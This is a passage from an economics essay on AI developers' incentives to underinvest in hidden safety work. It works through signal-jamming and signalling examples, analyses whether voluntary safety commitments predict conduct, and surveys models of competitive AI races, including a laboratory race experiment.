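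Suppose shareholders keep any manager whose estimated ability is at least average. If ability and luck both have a variance of 1, a small rise in profit increases the manager's chance of staying by 28 percentage points per unit of profit. If the variance of ability is 4, the increase is only 18 points per unit, because fewer managers are close to the cutoff. Greater uncertainty about ability therefore reduces the temptation to sacrifice the future, even though φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

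Loss and Renucci (2020), in *Career Concerns and Belief Precision about Talent*, likewise find that when workers compete for promotion, effort can rise as employers become surer of their talent. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, finds that the effect of uncertainty depends on how effort changes what can be learned about ability from results. The budget example is therefore a better fit for a developer whose valuation changes gradually than for one that must reach a certain standing to raise any money.

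### Owners who hold for the long term

Owners who don't plan to sell shares or raise new money have less reason to care what outsiders think of their company's ability. In the budget example, if the owners give reputation half as much weight, safety spending rises from 0.40 to 0.53. If they give it no weight, spending returns to 0.80. Stein makes a similar point about companies with large cash reserves, which can invest without issuing new shares. A developer that needs new investors every year to pay for computing power has more reason to care about its reputation.

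However, owners who sell quickly do not always cause the problem. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, when a good long-term investment raises the share price at once, even a shareholder who sells next month benefits. Hidden safety work does not raise the price at once, because investors don't know about it.

Bebchuk and Levit find that managers sacrifice less long-term value when they are harder to replace and have a larger stake in the company's final value. But protecting managers from dismissal also protects bad ones, so even long-term shareholders may accept some short-termism. Short-term shareholders want the same degree of protection, because everyone can see the company's rules for replacing managers and a harmful rule lowers the share price before these shareholders sell. Taking away their votes would therefore achieve nothing in this model.

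The effect of ownership also depends on how companies pay their managers. The economist Piccolo notes that Stein, like Bebchuk and Stole, assumes that managers care about the share price but does not explain why their contracts would make them care. The legal scholar Fried argues that long-term owners do not always want what creates the most value, because they too can profit when managers destroy value.

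### Safety work that improves the product

The conflict is weaker when safety work also makes a model more capable. Suppose a tenth of all safety spending has the same effect on revenue and the score as capability spending. When φ is 0.5, the developer in the budget example then spends 0.44 on safety instead of 0.40. But it would also spend more if outsiders could see everything, 0.89 instead of 0.80, so it still spends only half as much as it would then. The gap closes completely only when 60% of safety spending has this effect, at which point the developer would put its whole budget into safety whether or not outsiders could see everything.

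Holmström and Milgrom's result on complementary tasks suggests that the pressure to cut safety work will be stronger for some kinds than for others. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to customers, so a developer that wants to look capable has a reason to do it. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does little to raise the model's scores. A developer could therefore increase its total safety spending while neglecting the work that protects people other than its customers.

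### Incidents and other evidence of safety

Outsiders may also have some evidence of safety, such as a record of incidents or an independent rating. Kaarbøe and Olsen analyse two performance measures that both depend on the same ability, each with its own noise. Applied to the budget example, this means that outsiders see the benchmark score and also a safety signal equal to ability plus safety spending plus noise. They raise their estimate of ability by φC for each unit of the score and by φS for each unit of the safety signal. Safety spending becomes

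s = 0.4/(0.5 + φC − φS)

The weight on each measure depends on how noisy it is. The results below assume that ability and the noise in the score both have a variance of 1.

| Variance of noise in the safety signal | φC | φS | Safety spending (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The safety signal raises spending by rewarding safety work directly and by leading outsiders to rely less on the score. When both measures are equally noisy, their effects on the developer's choice cancel out and spending returns to 0.80. But a poor signal raises spending only a little. Severe accidents are so rare that an accident-free record resembles the noisier signals in the table, whereas a signal based on frequent, visible failures could raise spending substantially.

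This assumes that outsiders see safety as evidence of an ability they value. If investors think that preventing accidents takes a different skill from building powerful models, and pay only for the latter, φS is zero and the safety signal has no effect. But what investors reward can change. Aghion and Stein (2008), who study how companies choose between growth and profit margins, suggest that the stock market can shift its emphasis from one to the other. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) also offers some evidence that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves.

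In the model, a noisy measure of safety spending alone would have no effect. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that publishing a further measure leaves incentives unchanged if it adds nothing to outsiders' estimate of talent. In the budget example, outsiders are already certain that the developer spends 0.40 on safety. If an imperfect audit reports 0.60, they assume the auditor made a mistake, so the developer gets no credit for spending more. Only an exact audit would bring spending back to 0.80. Real outsiders are less certain about spending, so even an imperfect audit would probably change their minds somewhat.

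A signal of safety can also be too influential. If the variance of its noise is 0.8, slightly lower than that of the score, the developer spends 0.95 on safety, more than it would if outsiders could see everything. Bebchuk and Stole also find that companies invest too much when investors can see the amount invested but not its productivity.

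## The case that visible safety spending can be excessive

In most of the reputation models discussed so far, a developer knows no more about its own ability than outsiders do. A developer that does know it is competent or careful has a reason to prove it, which it can do by spending on safety where outsiders can see. It may then do more of this visible work than safety requires.

### Spence's model

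Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can identify productive workers before seeing them work. In his main example, education doesn't make workers more productive, but productive people find it easier. If employers pay educated workers more, productive people will get enough education to set themselves apart, and others will decide it isn't worth the effort.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. In a hypothetical example, a developer gains 4 if outsiders believe it is competent at safety. A unit of visible safety spending, such as a round of published testing, costs a competent developer 1 and an incompetent developer 2, because testers find more faults for the incompetent developer to repair.

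| Visible safety spending | Competent developer's gain minus cost | Incompetent developer's gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 | 2 |
| 2 units | 2 | 0 |
| 3 units | 1 | −2 |

If outsiders took 1 unit of visible safety spending as proof of competence, an incompetent developer would copy it for a net gain of 2. If they require 2 units, an incompetent developer gains nothing by copying, so it spends nothing and outsiders can tell it from a competent one.

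Suppose only the first unit prevents any harm, and this harm would cost the public 3. A competent developer then spends 2 units when 1 would be best for everyone. An incompetent developer spends nothing, although a unit would cost it only 2 and save the public 3. Signalling still does some good here, because if outsiders could see competence directly, neither developer would gain by protecting the public and neither would spend anything.

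In practice, a competent developer may have to spend more than 2 units. If outsiders expect 3, it has to spend 3, even though they learn no more than they would from 2. Any amount from 2 to 4 can become the norm, which is why Spence thought that people might systematically overinvest in education. Autor concludes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that a free market can produce too much information, since the information may be worth less than it costs to reveal.

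Signalling can even leave every developer worse off. If three quarters of developers are competent and nobody signals, outsiders value each developer at the average of 3. If competent developers signal, they end up with 2 and incompetent ones with nothing. But a competent developer can't stop on its own, because outsiders would assume it was incompetent.

If safety spending costs competent and incompetent developers the same amount, say 1 per unit, incompetent developers will copy any amount that competent ones are willing to spend, and outsiders will learn nothing. Both may still keep spending. Suppose half of all developers are competent, and outsiders assume that any developer without a published safety policy is incompetent. Each developer will spend up to 2 on a policy to avoid being judged incompetent. Spence points out that job requirements can persist for the same reason, even though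 employers learn nothing from them.

AI may bring the two costs closer. If AI tools cut the incompetent developer's cost from 2 to 1.25 and leave the competent developer's at 1, separating them takes 3.2 units. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* shows that when AI reduces the cost of imitation, both kinds of sender may settle on the same signal, so nobody can tell them apart.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) studies workers whose early work both builds and demonstrates their skill. Without AI, they work harder than they would if employers could see their ability. When they can buy AI output and submit it as their own, the less able do so. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able then have to work even harder to stand out. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort, and workers put too little effort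 into building skill. A developer whose own models can write its safety policies and test reports is in a similar position, because it can publish impressive documents with little work.

### Spending that investors can see but not judge

Bebchuk and Stole find that companies overinvest when investors can see how much they invest but not how productive the investment is. This is also a kind of signalling. Companies with good projects have more reason to invest, so investors can read heavy investment as a sign of a good project.

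Suppose a safety programme costing $I million saves a developer $2k√I million in later losses, where k is 1.5 for a well-run programme and 1 for a badly run one. The net saving is greatest when the developer spends $2.25 million on a well-run programme or $1 million on a badly run one. Managers know which kind they have and care equally about the current share price and the company's eventual value.

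If spending $2.25 million were enough to convince investors, the managers of a badly run programme would spend it too. Investors would credit them with a net saving of $2.25 million, though the true figure would be $0.75 million. The average of the two is $1.5 million, more than the $1 million the managers get by spending the right amount for their programme. Copying would keep benefiting them until the required spending reached $4 million, so the well-run developer spends $4 million. This reduces its net saving from $2.25 million to $2 million, so convincing investors costs it $0.25 million.

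### More visible work, less hidden work

Bebchuk and Stole's results for visible and hidden investment can both apply to the same developer. The developer may do too much of the safety work that outsiders see, such as published policies, evaluations and research papers, and too little of the work they don't see, such as protecting its models from theft or following up a worrying internal test.

A developer can spend too much on visible safety work without spending too much on safety overall, as an extension of the earlier budget example shows. Suppose that visible and hidden safety work are equally useful, so that spending v on visible work and h on hidden work is worth 0.2 × ln(v) + 0.2 × ln(h). Capability spending still brings in 0.5 per unit in revenue, plus φ in reputation when outsiders can't see where the money went. With φ at 0.5, the developer spends 0.2/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.20, on hidden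 work. It spends 0.40 on visible work, because outsiders can see that this money didn't go to capability and account for that when they interpret the benchmark score. A careful developer may have to spend more than 0.40 on visible work to distinguish itself from careless ones.

| Situation | Visible safety work | Hidden safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
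| Hidden work, no need to signal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hidden work, signal requires 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Hidden work, signal requires 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the last two rows, the developer does too much visible work and too little hidden work. Its total is below 0.80 in one row and above 0.80 in the other, so an observer could not detect the problem from the total alone. In either case, cutting the safety budget would be a poor remedy if it reduced hidden work.

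In the table, extra visible work takes money from capability. If managers instead fix the safety budget at 0.60 and the signal requires 0.50, only 0.10 remains for hidden work. A safety team with a fixed number of staff faces this tradeoff between visible and hidden work whenever it writes a public report.

### Safety as a hidden quality of a product

A developer gains by proving that it is careful only if somebody rewards it for being careful. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives two examples from the car industry that point in opposite directions. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign, but the campaign gave it no advantage over its rivals. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

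Even customers who value safety may have to infer it from other signs, such as price. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) models a company without competitors that knows how likely its product is to injure people, while customers can judge this only from the price. Safer products cost more to make, and the company compensates injured customers for some of their losses.

Suppose a riskier design saves $2 per unit in production but injures one more customer in every hundred. If the company pays $100 per injury, the riskier design adds $1 per unit in expected compensation and is still $1 cheaper overall. A company with the safer design can prove it by charging a high price. The high price reduces sales, and lost sales would hurt a company with the riskier design more because it earns more on each unit.

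If the company pays $300 per injury, the riskier design costs $1 more overall. The safer company then shows that it is safer by charging a low price, which brings in more customers and therefore more claims. The maker of a riskier product could not afford the claims from that many customers. At $200 per injury, the two designs cost the same, so customers cannot tell from the price which is safer.

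In Daughety and Reinganum's model, customers can work out the true level of safety except when costs are equal, but products are still less safe on average than they would be if customers could see it directly. When injuries are expensive for the company, the need to distort its price makes a safer design less profitable, so the company stops looking for improvements sooner. When injuries are cheap for the company, riskier designs are more profitable, so it may do extra research to find a cheaper, less safe version of what it already has.

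When injuries are expensive, the company would favour a legal minimum safety standard before starting its research. The standard would rule out the riskiest products, so makers of safer ones could distort their prices less. In the later *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2008) let the company either pay to disclose its safety or signal it through price. They find that it sometimes signals through price when disclosure would be more efficient.

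Price is probably a weaker guide to safety for AI than it is in the economic model. AI developers have rivals, so a low price may reflect competition instead of confidence in the product's safety. Customers in the economic model also care about safety because they are the ones who get hurt, whereas AI customers would have less reason to pay for protection against a system that helps someone attack a stranger.

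### Costly signals by AI developers

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the concept of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. The report describes four ways a signal can be costly. The last column of the table adds what each would need to satisfy Spence's condition that the signal cost a careless developer more than a careful one.

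| Mechanism | Example from CSET | When it would cost a careless developer more |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models | If outsiders notice and punish broken promises |
| Sunk costs: paid at the start | Large investments in testing facilities | If it has more faults to find and repair |
| Instalment costs: paid later | Continuing verification of AI systems | If it is more likely to fail the checks |
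| Reducible costs: paid at the start but recoverable | Research into models whose workings people can understand | If it makes less use of the results |

CSET warns that signals can conflict with security and privacy, and that companies and governments may judge a signal's cost differently. For instance, a facility that costs a wealthy developer very little may look to a legislator like a serious commitment.

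Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) takes the broader view that anything outsiders can observe about a developer may serve as a signal, whether or not the developer intended it. The signal's value depends on how reliably it accompanies good conduct. A developer can send an easy signal without changing what it does, while a more demanding one may put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Rosenstock also warns that once companies know a signal is rewarded, they may pursue the signal itself until it no longer indicates good conduct.

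xAI offers a possible example. It had set a limit for its models on MASK, a test of honesty, where a higher score counts against the model. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. The published number made xAI look accountable, but the company could decide for itself when the number applied.

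### Do safety promises predict conduct?

Many safety announcements cost little to make or reverse. A careless developer can copy them, so they don't help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones. They also waste little money, so the worry about excessive spending applies mainly to expensive signals.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed the same voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators and relied on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, so signing revealed little about how much a company would later document.

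Signing early was more informative. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored far higher than non-members. But the early signers and Forum members include the largest AI developers, to which the commitments applied most directly, so neither difference shows that signing early or joining the Forum changed any company's behaviour.

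Every company had reported its models' capabilities. Only two had published evidence that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and 11 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. One would expect this pattern if companies favoured visible work. However, Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scores can therefore show whether promises predict further visible work, but not hidden work.

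OpenAI publicly committed to giving its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the announcement, and outsiders could not check the allocation as it happened.

Developers can also change their promises after benefiting from them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the safety frameworks in which developers commit to testing their models and acting on the results. Across 12 revisions by seven developers, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

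When developers published an account of their changes, they did not clearly identify 64% of the significant ones, and they did not mention 30% at all. They did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version made this optional, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the revision.

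Zhu used language models to check the classifications, with no second human coder, and does not infer that developers meant to hide anything. Even so, the results weaken the case for treating these frameworks as costly signals. Breaking a public promise harms a developer only if people find out, so a developer that expects to rewrite its promises unnoticed can make them as easily as one that intends to keep them.

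The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The grades are expert judgments, not a statistical test of whether promises predict conduct, and the institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures.

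Some choices more clearly sacrifice revenue. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer indifferent to those uses would have had less reason to refuse, since it would have lost the same money without avoiding anything it cared about. Withholding a finished model can also mean giving up revenue, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. But Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of its views on surveillance and weapons than of how thoroughly it tests its models, and the index's experts still criticised its other military work.

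Arbel proposes public rankings and awards for safety research because a developer cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to win them. Such honors would be more informative than promises, but not necessarily about safety, since Arbel notes that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general capability. Where they do, a capable but careless developer would achieve a high score more easily than a careful developer with weaker models, and the ranking would reward capability rather than safety.

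## The case that competition and unpaid harm matter more than hidden information

Developers might spend too little on safety even if outsiders could see exactly how able they were and how they divided their budgets. They do not pay for harm to third parties, and time and money spent on safety can let a rival get ahead. Several recent models describe this competition.

### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

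A hypothetical example, much simpler than their model, shows how such a race works. Several identical developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and nothing is hidden from anyone. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to the share of its budget that it spends on speed. If it wins, the chance that its system causes a disaster equals that share, so a winner that spent 20% on speed has a 20% chance of causing one. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses $100 billion.

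If there are n developers and each makes its best choice given what the others do, the share that each spends on speed is

(n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Number of developers | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected gain per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $0 |
| 4 | 27% | −$9 billion |
| 10 | 31% | −$24 billion |

Moving faster helps a developer by raising its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. One of two equal developers already has a one-half chance, so it can gain at most another half, whereas one of ten equal developers can gain up to nine tenths.

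With more than three developers, each expects to lose by racing but would lose more by dropping out. If one of four developers left, the other three would still have a 25% chance of causing a disaster, so the one that left would lose $25 billion on average, compared with $9 billion if it stayed. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

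If all four developers halved their spending on speed, each could expect to make $8 billion instead of losing $9 billion. But a developer that went back to its old speed, secretly or openly, while the others stayed slower would make $10 billion, so an agreement to slow down would not last without some way to enforce it.

In the full model, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed across the industry, which makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, three in the example above, firms go from expecting to gain from AGI to expecting to be worse off, yet they still race.

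Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the industry is below this critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can increase both speed and safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in one with few. According to UChicago Harris, the economists see a case for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and for a cautious public project that might lead private firms to slow down.

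*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, treating the decision to deploy as an investment that a firm can postpone. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as quickly as possible despite expecting a loss. Greater catastrophic risk makes this region larger. A firm that believes coming second means certain ruin will prefer a slim chance of surviving as the winner, however dangerous the technology is.

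### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

Competition can also distort when a developer releases a finished system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two developers whose systems may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. Release reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the developer withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If it is safe and the rival enters later, the first developer keeps more than half of the market.

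Suppose the market is worth $100 million in each of two periods to developers with safe systems, and an unsafe release costs $450 million in liability. Developers that release together share the market and the liability. The two developers' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The table gives one developer's average profit in three cases, in millions of dollars, calculated with the formulas of Choi and his co-authors.

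| Case | Both wait | Both release now | It releases, rival waits | It waits, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of being unsafe, perfect tests, first developer keeps 70% of the market | 40 | 35 | 46 | 24 |
| The same, but first developer keeps 60% | 40 | 35 | 38 | 32 |
| 25% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, first developer keeps 60% | 17 | 19 | 8 | 30 |

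In the top row, each developer is better off releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested systems and make $35 million each, although they would make $40 million each if both waited for the tests.

When the first developer keeps only 60% of the market, each does best by matching the other's choice. Both may wait, but if each expects the other to release, both will release. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out.

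The bottom row shows the opposite problem. Tests are less reliable, so a developer can best learn whether its system is safe by watching its rival release a similar one. A developer makes $30 million if its rival takes this risk alone, but only $19 million if they share it. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and make $17 million each. This is too much delay for the developers, but the public may prefer it because an unsafe release could do far more harm than the developers pay for.

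Choi and colleagues find that a race is more likely when the systems are more similar. If one system being safe means the other is probably safe too, a developer can expect to face its rival in the later market, so it gains more from a head start. The economists consider this case important because many AI products build on similar models and methods.

Their model also separates the problem of competition from that of unpaid harm. A single developer with no rivals would release at the right time if its liability were

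D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm from an unsafe system and C is the benefit that customers get for each dollar of the developer's profit. If customers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, liability should be half the harm, because the developer also ignores half the benefit. With liability at this level, two developers that coordinated would choose the right date. Two rivals might still release too early, so making developers pay for harm would not be enough.

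### When competition rewards safety

Tsoy finds a setting in which competition instead increases safety training. One developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a fine. Both the developer and the agencies can buy extra safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so agencies buy more safety training than they would if they set their budgets together.

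The size of the effect depends on how many businesses there are, m, and how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. Compared with its value to the industry as a whole, a cut in one business's accident costs is worth more to that business by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five businesses and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the training data halves accident costs, each business ends up with about 53% more safety data than it would if the businesses chose together.

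This result compares businesses that compete with the same businesses acting together, so it does not mean that every additional rival makes products safer. More rivals leave each business with less profit to protect, and in the model the safety level that a business would choose for itself falls as their number rises.

These businesses are not AI developers either. The developer has no competitors in the main version of the model and benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, has the same bargaining power as its customers, and must do four times as much safety training to double the benefit to them. As long as the businesses also do some training of their own, the developer does only about a quarter of the training that would be most profitable for the industry.

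Tsoy's model makes the crucial assumption that safety helps a business against its rivals, whereas in the race models it puts a developer at a disadvantage. Tsoy's businesses also pay for their own accidents, extra safety training never makes their product less useful, and there is no prize for finishing first. Making developers pay for their own accidents would not by itself reverse the result of a race. If only the developer that caused a disaster lost $100 billion in the earlier example, four developers would spend 21% of their budgets on speed instead of 27%, still more than the 17% that two would spend.

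Competition may therefore improve some kinds of safety and weaken others. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that customers complain when models are unreliable, and that once one developer finds a fix, its rivals face pressure to find one too. Anthropic hopes for a broader "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and others have to match it. Tsoy's model supports this for faults that customers notice and pay for, but it excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main focus of the race models.

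### How much each cause contributes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of not bearing the full risk. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out what all three have at stake. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of computing power, and slower progress gives it more time to reduce the risk.

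Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total risk, added up over the whole period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the prize to an early arrival, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points.

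Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer bears only a third of the risk it adds, so it demands three times the reduction before it will wait. The remaining 7.5 points come from the chance of losing the prize to a rival. Under a common rule that slowed all three developers together, none would fall behind, and a reduction of 0.25 points would justify waiting another month.

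| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the risk it adds, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap in risk between racing and the common rule has two causes: competition that rewards speed, and developers' failure to count all the risk they add. These causes multiply each other, so the share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the reward for speed closes 91% of the gap if done first, but only 39% if developers already count all of that risk. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the failure to count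 the full risk becomes the larger cause.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chooses the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to explain such a race, but not whether the prize actually rewards speed that strongly. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

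The common rule also reflects only what would be best for the developers. It leaves out harm to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from better models, so its 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

In Gan's model, adding developers has much the same effect as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed total, but assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's risk at a given research share. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of risk, research shares can fall as the industry grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

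More safety work reduces risk less than it might seem to. In the model, if all three developers raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond to the lower danger by spending 75% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it can reduce risk but does not slow the race.

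One developer acting alone also has a limited effect. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone.

Full publication of capability research would, in theory, work as well as the common rule. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face all the extra risk from its own discoveries because they would advance everyone's models. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could use what they publish.

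Reputation may still matter. Part of the reward for arriving first may be that investors conclude the winner is the most able developer and give it more money. Gan's model does not separate this benefit from the customers and profits that an early lead brings. A large effect of competition is therefore compatible with signal jamming, and the two could reinforce each other.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

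Hidden information also affects a race directly, because developers may not know how far their rivals have got. A model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) suggests that this ignorance can be useful. Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to provide, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its system causes no disaster.

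Suppose a team's only rival provides no safety. If the team is 0.7 ahead in capability, it can provide safety of almost 0.7 and still win, which leaves a chance of disaster just over 30%. If it is only 0.1 ahead, it can provide almost 0.1, which leaves a chance just over 90%. Teams that know they are nearly level therefore cut almost all their safety work. Armstrong and his co-authors found that, when teams are hostile enough to each other, the race becomes more dangerous as they learn more about everyone's capabilities.

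Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that the effect of open information on safety depends on the smallest lead that guarantees victory. In their version, luck and other factors also matter, so the weaker team sometimes wins. Knowing each other's capabilities still makes closely matched teams more reckless, but it makes teams that are far apart more careful, because cutting safety precautions would do little to change who wins. When guaranteeing victory takes a larger lead, this second effect is stronger, and open information usually makes the race safer.

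Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer safety precautions, and because each team can rely on the others' safety work instead of doing its own.

In both models, the teams make a single choice and cannot react to one another afterwards. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by executives' calls that September to slow frontier development, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

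The firms can restrain each other without an outside authority. Each moves no faster than its safety work because it knows its rival would respond to racing by racing too. This works only if the danger is great enough, because at low risk racing is more profitable than mutual restraint. At high risk, always racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. In between, the firms may settle on either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing.

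Greater danger thus makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it makes racing more likely. The models differ in what happens to the firm that is not in front. If coming second means ruin, danger gives a firm no reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can keep making profits as long as neither gets ahead of safety.

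Secrecy weakens this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The table applies their formula to made-up values. In this example, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10% a year. Safety advances half as fast as a firm developing at full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

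| Yearly risk of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Longest period of secrecy that allows mutual restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because the firms race even without secrecy |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

A shorter period of secrecy helps most when the risk is moderate. At a risk of 5.5%, firms could restrain each other if they deployed their models after three months, but not if they waited six. The analysis assumes an AI model creates no danger until the firm deploys it, so it leaves out accidents and misuse inside the company.

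These conclusions about openness differ because developers use information differently in each model. When teams choose only once, a team that learns about a rival can judge how much safety it can maintain without losing the race. When firms can keep adjusting, they can use the same knowledge to detect and punish a rival that speeds up. AI developers release models often and watch one another closely, which is more like the second case. But if the last stage of a race were very short, a developer might discover too late to respond that its rival had sped up.

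### A race in the laboratory

People seem to react to what a rival has just done. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately.

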